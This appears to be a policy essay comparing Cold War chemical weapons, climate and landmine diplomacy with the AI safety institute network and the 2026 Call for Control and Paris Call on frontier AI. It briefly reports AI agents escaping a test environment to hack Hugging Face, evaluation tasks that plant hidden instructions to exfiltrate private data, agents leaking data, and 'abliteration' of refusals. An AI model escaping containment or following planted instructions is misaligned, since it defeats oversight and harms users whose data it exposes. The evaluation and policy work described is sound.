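By the end of the Cold War, the United States had about 28,600 metric tons of chemical agents and the Soviet Union had 39,967, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization*. On 23 September 1989, the two governments signed a memorandum in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to exchange data on these stocks and test ways of checking them. A declassified draft of the American declaration, the Department of Defense's *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding*, lists sarin, VX, mustard gas and the components of newer weapons. In June 1990, they signed an agreement to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. Its preamble committed them to begin "without waiting" for the multilateral convention to enter into force.

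That convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. The bilateral work contributed more practical knowledge than treaty text. The first phase of the memorandum, completed in 1990, consisted of exchanges of general data and reciprocal visits. The second phase, with more detailed data and five inspections by each country, took place only in 1994, too late to influence the drafting. A history of the programme published by the Federation of American Scientists describes the experience, probably fairly, as valuable for the bilateral destruction agreement and useful "to some extent" for the convention.

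The 1990 destruction agreement never entered into force. Russia was short of money and slow to start, and the bilateral text became largely redundant once the convention took effect in April 1997. The agreement would have let each side keep 5,000 tons, while the convention required both to destroy everything, subject to inspection by an international body in The Hague. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. A bilateral agreement can evidently fail without stopping a multilateral one, and the multilateral one can be stricter.

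Middle powers did much of the final drafting of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Australia presented a complete compromise text in March 1992, when the Geneva talks were stuck on many small points. A German diplomat, Adolf von Wagner, chaired the committee that finished the convention later that year.

The best alternative account is that the end of the Cold War produced both the bilateral agreements and the convention. UN talks had been under way for about 25 years. Congress had ordered the destruction of the older American stockpile in 1986, three years before the Jackson Hole memorandum. According to the FAS chronology, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced in January 1989 that his country had ended production and planned to begin destroying its stocks. Both governments were already moving towards disarmament when they signed. However, FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming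 Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes the memorandum as an effort to help the convention through negotiation, ratification and implementation, a goal it says had been American policy since 1984. The memorandum was therefore meant to help the convention, but this doesn't establish how much it did.

### Climate: the announcement before Paris

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and planned to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Neither country's targets were legally binding. On 12 December 2015, nearly 200 parties adopted the Paris Agreement.

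The wording of the Paris Agreement is the best evidence that the joint announcement helped. Since 1992 the UN climate regime had rested on "common but differentiated responsibilities", which in practice put the burden of cutting emissions on a fixed list of rich countries. The United States would not accept a new treaty on that basis and China would not drop the principle, which made this one of the hardest disputes in the negotiations. Their announcement kept the phrase and added "in light of different national circumstances", so that a country's duties could change as the country did. The UN conference in Lima adopted the same addition a month later, and it is in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement.

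The United States and China also helped the Paris Agreement take effect quickly. It needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of global emissions. The two countries, which together produced about 38%, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement entered into force that November, far sooner than most governments had expected.

But much of the Paris Agreement was already in place. In Durban in 2011, governments had agreed to reach a new deal by 2015 that would apply to all countries. In Warsaw in 2013, they invited each country to prepare its own contribution, which removed the need to bargain over national targets. The EU had settled on a 40% cut in emissions by 2030 three weeks before the Beijing announcement. China already wanted to burn less coal, mainly to reduce air pollution in its cities, and might well have offered the same target without Obama's involvement.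 Paris was also fairly easy to join because each country could choose its own target.

Smaller states also had influence. New Zealand proposed legally requiring countries to submit targets but not to meet them, which allowed the United States to join without a Senate vote. The Marshall Islands, which is too small to be a middle power, assembled a coalition of rich and poor states that pushed for the 1.5°C goal. France ran the conference and spent most of a year preparing for it.

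Some agreement would therefore probably have been reached in 2015 even without the US–China announcement, but it seems much less likely that it would have had the same wording and entered into force within a year. The failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, where the United States and China were openly at odds, is often cited as evidence that their accord was necessary, but Copenhagen also differed from Paris in its design and in how the hosts ran it. The bilateral deal could not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement permanently. The country left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

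### Landmines: a treaty without the great powers

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The established UN forums worked by consensus, and a revision of the existing rules in May 1996 had restricted mines without banning them. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and a few other states therefore pursued a ban outside those forums, together with a campaign of non-governmental organisations. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, states could decide by a two-thirds majority, so no single state had a veto.

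At the Oslo talks on a landmine ban, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay before some obligations took effect, and permission to keep certain mixed mine systems. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals and did not join. The sponsors chose to lose the most powerful potential member rather than weaken the ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force in March 1999 and eventually had more than 160 parties, but Russia and China did not join.

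The treaty's supporters argue that it also changed behaviour outside its membership. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped. China has for years voted for the UN resolution that supports the treaty. The United States has scarcely used such mines since 1991, and in 2014 Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump lifted that restriction in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, but in 2024 he supplied mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022. The treaty seems to have put real pressure on non-members mainly when they had little military need for mines.

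The rival explanation is that the states that signed the Mine Ban Treaty had little need for mines. The United States banned mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, and armies with precision weapons already had less use for mines. Most of the signatories faced no likely invasion after the Cold War, so they gave up little by signing, and some would probably have abandoned mines without a treaty.

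The withdrawals support this reading. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty during the war, although the text doesn't provide for suspension and prevents a party at war from completing its withdrawal. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat doesn't fully explain the withdrawals. Still, the treaty didn't include the great powers, which left its members exposed when one of those powers, Russia, attacked a neighbour with the weapon they had given up.

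### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Arms control negotiators could count what they were limiting, such as missile warheads or tons of sarin, and destroying a weapon reduced the total. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours, so deleting one copy does little to prove that no others remain. The advanced chips used to train models are easier to count, and large data centres are hard to hide, but counting chips does not show what is running on them. Governments cannot count emissions directly either, but they can estimate them from the fuel that a country burns.

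Inspection methods existed before the treaties required them. The IAEA and Euratom were about ten years old in 1967, and the long dispute over safeguards for the Non-Proliferation Treaty was mostly about who would inspect whom. Chemists could already identify nerve agents in a sample. For AI, there is no agreed way to measure a dangerous ability. A test can show that a model can help make a weapon, but a model that fails the test may succeed when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools. The 1989 US–Soviet memorandum on chemical weapons may be the most useful precedent, because the two sides tried out inspections on a small scale while the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated. The landmine treaty relies on self-reporting and has no standing inspectorate, which is easier to accept when a neighbour's cheating would be dangerous but not decisive.

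States owned almost all warheads, chemical munitions and mines, whereas private companies own most frontier AI models. IAEA inspectors do visit commercial power stations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private factories, so the difference is smaller than it looks. But those industries did not depend on making weapons, so a chemical company could give up nerve gas and go on selling fertiliser. An AI company would have to limit the product it sells, and its government would have to hold back an industry it may be counting on for growth and military strength. Climate negotiators faced the same difficulty with oil and coal, and the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target.

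## AI safety institutes: a summit, then bilateral memoranda, then a network

AI safety institutes have largely taken on the job of working out how to measure dangerous abilities in AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and TIME reports that other countries followed. Two pairs of governments then made agreements in April and May 2024, and a network of ten members held its first meeting that November. Technical links between institutes have mostly survived changes of government so far, though the American institute now has a different mission. The evidence that the two bilateral agreements led to the network is much weaker than the evidence that these links can survive such changes.

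### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The United States and Britain signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed. Contracts could seriously limit this sharing, since a company that shows one institute an unreleased model may forbid that institute to pass on the results. Both governments said they would seek similar arrangements with other countries.

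Britain announced an AI safety partnership with Canada on 20 May 2024. Canada had not yet given details of its own institute, and the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) is mostly about sharing resources. The two countries would arrange secondments and share computing power, including the British institute's priority access to a national computing facility. They planned joint research with the American institute, hoped to sign a memorandum later, and committed to developing an international network.

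The plan for that network became public almost at once, when the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced it at the Seoul summit on 21 May. The same day, a group of governments at the summit issued a statement of intent on AI safety science. Italy and Germany had signed the statement and were potential members of the network, but Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed in September that the last place would go to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which became the first chair.

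The two bilateral agreements included only three of these ten members, and the second came a day before the Seoul statement, too late to have contributed much to the network's creation. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presents the network as building on the Seoul statement, which was multilateral. The U.S. Department of Commerce's launch announcement credits Bletchley, Seoul and work in the G7 and the OECD, but neither bilateral agreement. The bilateral agreements may still have helped in practice, because American and British officials already had plans for joint testing when the network needed a leader.

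From the start, the United States kept its most sensitive testing outside the network. In the same announcement, it introduced a US-only taskforce, with members from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber dangers. The network's agenda covered less sensitive subjects: AI-generated content, methods for testing models, and a common approach to assessing risk. Governments and foundations pledged over $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The US government's share, $3.8 million, was to come through USAID, the aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year.

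### What each side promised

The five institute agreements differ more in detail than in kind.

| Agreement | Information | Joint tests | Staff exchanges | Sensitive channels | The network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK, April 2024 | All activities, within laws and contracts | At least one, on a public model | To explore | None named | Similar deals with other countries |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Expertise and work on standards | Shared expertise for existing tests | Yes, including secondments | None named | Committed to developing one |
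| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Capabilities, risks and testing practice | Joint research on methods | Possible | None named | Explicit support |
| Canada–Korea, July 2026 | Risks, methods, tools and evaluations | To explore shared tools and methods | Not mentioned | None named | Not mentioned |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Regular exchanges on capabilities and risks | To explore coordinated evaluations | To explore | Five Eyes, where appropriate | Not mentioned |

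Only the first of these agreements contains a definite promise to test a model together, but the governments described several of them only in summaries or press releases, so the signed texts may promise more. Officials also described the plan for staff exchanges differently for different audiences. The British summary says the institutes would "explore" them, while the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists "expert personnel exchanges" as one way the institutes would develop shared capabilities.

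### What the joint tests involved

The network's first exercise, in November 2024, was plausibly the test that Washington and London had promised each other in their memorandum, though the American announcement doesn't link the two. American, British and Singaporean experts led the exercise, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent things that were not in a text it had been given. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results.

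In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The network's published exercises include no such pre-release tests. Each company had to give both governments access to its model, which would have been harder to arrange for all ten of the network's members.

A second network exercise followed in February 2025. Its multilingual part tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026).

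 The institutes looked at five kinds of harm, including privacy violations and violent crime, and checked whether the models' safeguards held outside English.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. Every member except the United States took part.

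For the Singaporean strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, or completed a harmless one without falling into the trap. Singapore ran two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, with simulated tools. Two other models judged the results, and human annotators from the institutes made their own judgements.

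The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates also depend on competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task by being unable to use the tools. The judging models disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. Both tested models attempted each task only once per language and are now well behind the frontier. The finding about automated judges is therefore more useful than the scores.

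In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. The choice of exercise affected the success rate far more than any setting. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process hardly helped, and ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five, so an institute with a small budget can save money on both. The testers also used an American version of one set of exercises, which the US institute had made public, so American technical work contributed even though American officials took no part.

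*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each institute did in the network's three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them, although Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third. Published records don't show whether the two countries chose this role. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise.

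Singapore and South Korea followed up the network's third exercise with a joint project. Testers in that exercise had noticed that agents found it hard to handle sensitive data properly even when nobody was attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two countries' institutes tested three agents on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks. Each institute built its own test environment so that they could check whether the results depended on one institute's setup. None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents that finished a job often looked up information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. The network's work led to this bilateral project, but there is no equally clear example of a bilateral project leading to work by the network.

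### The American institute under a new government

On 3 June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would study foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. It would also defend American interests abroad against burdensome regulation. MeriTalk quotes Lutnick as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

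The change was smaller in practice than this suggests. The American taskforce of November 2024 had already covered cyber, biological and chemical risks, so the new mission kept the security part of the old one. According to NIST (2025), the centre stayed within the national standards agency and remained the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested.

American officials also kept meeting their foreign counterparts. The Australian Government lists the United States among those at a meeting of network directors in July 2025, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December. The network took its present name there, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the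 network's priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping the word "safety" may have made it easier for the Americans to stay, but the British statement doesn't give that as a reason, and the order of the two name changes doesn't show whether it did.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In effect, the United States, as the major partner, is staying in the network to steer it.

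It is less clear when the United States withdrew from joint testing. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) doesn't list it among the participants in the February 2025 exercise, but Adan and colleagues appear to include it. If the United States was already absent in February, the renaming in June can't have caused the withdrawal.

Most of this continuity is in the network, which is surprising if bilateral links are supposed to be more durable. The US–UK link has been less steady. In September 2025 Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum that included plans to develop the partnership between the two institutes and exchange staff. In December Washington suspended the deal over a trade dispute. The institutes may have kept working together, but including their cooperation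 in a broader deal had exposed it to a dispute unrelated to AI testing.

The partnership between Britain and Canada is a better example of an agreement surviving a change of leaders. It began under Rishi Sunak and Justin Trudeau, and their successors' governments renewed it in October 2026. Survival was also easier in this case, since neither country had turned against the idea of AI safety in the meantime.

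### What the later memoranda add

Much of what the 2026 agreements contain was already available in the network. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) covers evaluation methods, common standards and AI-generated content, all of which were on the network's agenda at its launch. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists support for the network as one of the three aims of Australia's memorandum with Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions two additions, staff exchanges and work on how AI could be used in cyberattacks, and both would help Australia's new institute.

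The renewed UK–Canada partnership goes further by providing for sensitive reports to be shared through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to the text printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The network can't easily offer this, because six of its ten members are outside Five Eyes. Australia's memorandum with Canada in March had not authorised the exchange of classified information.

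The network's members had been struggling with this problem. After San Diego they agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and make their results repeatable, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what information to share and what to withhold as an open question. A detailed account of how a tester got a model to help with a weapon could teach someone else to do it. When the members met in Seoul in 2026, Canada's institute published a proposal that evaluators be as transparent as possible, except about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber details. Two close allies with a secure channel can share those details with each other.

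The network has meanwhile turned to written guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full capabilities. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, had argued that the network should concentrate on work that benefits from many members, such as standards. This is a sensible division of labour, since a common method becomes more useful as more institutes adopt it, and secrets are easier to keep among fewer institutes.

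The later memoranda therefore make up for some of the network's weaknesses but do little to strengthen it. They could also help Canada, which has no documented experience of running models in the joint exercises, if the "coordinated evaluation activities" it is exploring with Britain take place.

The 2026 agreements seem to have had few drawbacks for their signatories. No public American objection to them is known, and the United States had little reason to object, since all four countries involved are American allies and belong to a network it helped to found. A disloyal ally could have signed just as easily, so Washington learns almost nothing about an ally's loyalty from the signatures. For the same reason, the institutes are a poor guide to what would happen if one of these countries signed a similar memorandum with China.

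### China outside the network

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement on which the network is based. The American launch announcement doesn't mention China, and it isn't clear whether Beijing ever asked to join. The political distance has grown since then. CAISI now investigates adversaries' AI systems, and ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* quotes the Australian minister Andrew Charlton describing the memorandum with Britain as "strengthening cooperation with democracies".

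China's closest counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris summit. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its main early role was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British institute, it is not a single government office with its own testing staff, so a foreign institute wanting to run a joint test would probably have to work with one of its members.

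No official Chinese response to the network itself seems to be on record. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, before any of the institutes existed, Beijing opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. The Chinese association appeared three months after the San Francisco meeting. It could have been a reply to the network, or equally a practical step, since China needed a body to represent it at meetings that other countries' institutes attended.

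China's absence could matter more as the network's methods settle. The best-practice document builds partly on an American one, and if China joined later, it might have to accept the document largely unchanged. Before the United States and China could agree to limit dangerous AI abilities, they would need to agree on how to measure them, and Chinese institutions have had no part in writing the network's methods for measuring them.

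## The middle-power declarations of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 two groups of governments, most of them middle powers, called for tighter control of frontier AI. Neither group included the United States or China. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly on 21 September. On 9 November France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten AI companies signed alongside the first six governments. Neither text is binding. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have punished a country for signing either one, though Canada signed both during a trade dispute with the United States. Britain did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish text, seems to have joined the Paris text slightly late, and hopes to broker a wider agreement in 2027.

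### What the Call for Control asks for

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre told the newspaper VG that he had launched the initiative because people at AI companies were themselves worried, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Supporters could also point to recent incidents. OpenAI said in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases, according to The Straits Times.

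Besides testing, common standards and incident reports, the signatories wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks, and they wanted countries in every region to be able to draw on scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution for standards and verification.

The signatories asked companies for "mandatory" testing but did not promise to pass laws requiring it. Most of their countries have no frontier developer to regulate, although they could still set conditions for selling models in their markets.

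Støre compared the institution he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified that agency's statute in 1957, more than a decade before the non-proliferation treaty gave the agency most of its inspection work. The comparison therefore offers some support for building an institution before agreeing on limits, but not for building one without the two leading powers.

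Press reports disagree on how many countries signed. The President of the Republic of Finland published a list of 22 names on 21 September. It covers twenty countries, since it includes both the Finnish president and prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries plus the Commission, which could reflect a late endorsement or a mistake. The Finnish list does not include France, Britain, Japan, India or South Korea.

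None of the twenty signatories is in Latin America. Eleven are members of NATO, and several others, including Australia and Bahrain, have close military ties to the United States. Washington therefore had little reason to see the group as a Chinese project, and observers could infer as little about a country's loyalty from its signature as from the institute memoranda. The public explanations were also mild. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards require international cooperation because the risks cross borders, and that governments had to keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries.

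### What the Paris Call adds

Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft took part. Governments had told developers what to do in September, and the main addition in Paris was that some of those developers signed a list of their own obligations.

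| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation with sufficient access | Disclosure of capabilities and known risks, support for independent evaluation where appropriate, shutdown mechanisms |
| Governments | Coordinated standards, shared reports of serious incidents, expertise for all regions | A common evaluation framework, clearer liability for large-scale damage, safe channels for whistleblowers |
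| United Nations | Explore an institution for standards, verification and meetings at capability thresholds | No request |
| Who signed | Governments and the European Commission | Governments, companies and civil-society groups |
| Legal force | None | None |

The most concrete promise is in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in which developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model's operation, including during training and internal use. The Call for Control asks for tests before deployment, which would come too late if a model caused harm while its developer was still training it. But the Paris signatories did not agree on when a developer should use the shutdown mechanisms, and they limited the promise to operations within the developer's control. That is a large exception for companies such as Mistral AI, which publish some models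 for download and cannot shut down other people's copies.

The signatories did acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", which means editing a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They agreed that this risk was important and that open models had benefits worth preserving, but they did not agree on how to respond to the risk.

Governments and companies also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The signatories gave the institutes' existing network a role in making results comparable. This could be useful because the network's exercises had found that small differences in method change the results. The arrangements for incidents are less settled. The signatories want rapid alerts and a shared way of classifying incidents, but they promised only to explore whether a cooperation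 mechanism would help.

The Paris Call asks for less than the September text in some respects. It does not call for mandatory testing before release, a UN institution or capability thresholds. Developers support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets outsiders test its models may not have to change anything. The strongest passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires nothing yet where no such standards exist.

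The companies may have signed because the text was mild, and the governments may have accepted a mild text so that the companies would sign. If so, the governments faced the same trade-off between depth and membership that Downs and his co-authors described among states. No account of the drafting is public, so this is a guess.

The published versions also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add verification. In both, the word appears only in a sentence about areas of consensus and creates no duty, but great powers have usually found verification the hardest part of arms control to accept.

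The lists of signatories changed overnight as well.

- **Canadian list, 9 November**: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies and four civil-society signatories. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil-society signatories were LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French research institute.
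- **Dutch list, 10 November**: the same six governments plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It has nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI, and omits the civil-society groups.

The Canadian government said it was updating the page and that the statement was open to new endorsements. This probably explains the three extra governments, but it doesn't explain Sakana's disappearance. Stanciuc still reported six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November.

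Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list had also signed the Call for Control: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other fifteen countries that signed the Call in September, including Australia, Germany and Singapore, are not on the list, and neither is the European Commission. Some may not have been invited. The Paris signatories cited the Call as part of the groundwork for their own text, which is better evidence of a link than the fact that the Call came first. But they cited it last of five, after the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the companies' Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian and a Security Council meeting on 23 September. Macron might well have held his meeting without the Call.

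### How Washington, Beijing and the critics responded

Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN. He was opposing the kind of institution the Call's signatories wanted, but he is not known to have named the Call or threatened anyone who signed it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to centralise control of AI, so Trump would probably have said much the same if Norway and Finland had done nothing.

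The American response to Paris was softer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, as Stanciuc reported, but the United States did not sign. Macron claimed afterwards that everyone had made commitments on evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. Washington has not published any such commitment from Bessent. His presence suggests that the administration did not regard the meeting as hostile, although governments also send officials to monitor meetings they distrust.

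Some signatories remained welcome in Washington's coalition. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain and Japan attended the American-led signing on 15 November, six days after Paris, as did three signatories of the Call for Control: Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

There is no known Chinese statement on either declaration. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian-language report, mentions that Washington and Beijing had both rejected calls to slow AI down, but neither declaration asks for a slowdown. China had little reason to attack texts whose signatories had not singled it out. It may also have been more interested in Trump, whom Xi Jinping was due to meet on 24 September. Senior officials from the two countries had already pledged further talks on AI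 safety on 20 September, so the Call, published the next day, cannot have prompted that pledge.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was much more supportive. Five days before the launch, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But he cannot create an institution without the support of member states, including some that would prefer not to have one.

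The sharpest documented criticism came from civil society. The French Center for AI Safety, CeSIA, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that its signatories had set no shared limits on risk. In September 2025 CeSIA had helped to organise an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", things that AI systems must never do or that nobody may use them for. By that standard the Paris Call was a disappointment, however many companies had signed it, because it contained no red lines and only seven weeks remained before the deadline. The French announcement also contained no timetable or sanctions, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how far they could work without the United States, China, Google and Meta. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international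 declaration on AI safety and security* raised similar practical problems.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objected to the order of work in the September initiative. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' reckless behaviour.

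Spielkamp is right that enforcement can start without a new agreement. It also avoids having to persuade reluctant states, at least for the EU, which has a law to enforce and a market that companies want to keep. But enforcing existing law helps less with models that nobody sells in Europe, or with developers in countries that don't want to enforce anything. A government can also fine a company while negotiating a treaty. The two plans compete only if officials and political attention are too scarce for both, which Spielkamp may suspect.

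### Canada between Washington and Beijing

Canada is the best place to look for political damage, because its relations with its major partner, the United States, were already poor. On 16 January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a trade deal in Beijing. Canada would admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and expected China to lower its duties on Canadian canola. Trump initially approved, but on 24 January he threatened a 100% tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Carney replied that Canada had no intention of seeking a free trade agreement with Beijing.

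He had a contractual reason to draw that line. The trade agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada has a clause on free trade deals with a "non-market" country, which in practice means mainly China. A member must give the others three months' notice before negotiating one. If it signs, the others can leave on six months' notice and continue without that member. Such a clause was only a possibility in the earlier signalling example, but the United States had secured this one years in advance, and it shaped how Canada described its dealings with China.

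Trade talks between Canada and the United States broke down in August. Canada signed the Call for Control a month later and the Paris Call in November.

| Date in 2026 | What Canada did | American response on record |
|---|---|---|
| January | Trade deal with China | Approval, then a threat of 100% tariffs |
| March | AI memorandum with Australia | None known |
| July | AI memorandum with South Korea | None known |
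| September | Signed the Call for Control | General rejection of global control, no known threat to Canada |
| October | Renewed AI partnership with Britain | None known |
| November | Signed the Paris Call | Bessent took part, no known threat to Canada |

The only threat followed the January deal with China. This fits the argument that signing with the rival is more alarming than signing with a group of friendly countries. But the deal also covered cars and farm exports, which Trump cares a great deal about, while the AI texts required nothing of American firms that they had not accepted themselves. One country's experience over one year is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

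Canada may have signed because it had less left to lose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a trade deal with Washington is worth 100 units to Canada, and signing an AI declaration reduces the chance of getting one by a tenth. If the chance is 60% while talks are going well, signing lowers it to 54%, which lowers the deal's expected value by 6 units. If the chance is only 10% after the talks collapse, signing lowers it to 9%, which lowers the expected value by 1 unit. A government that hesitated in July might therefore sign in September.

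The example leaves out that Canada still had more to lose. Most of its goods exports go to the United States, and Washington could have made access to that market much worse. A country in a bad dispute might even be more careful, to avoid giving the other side a new grievance.

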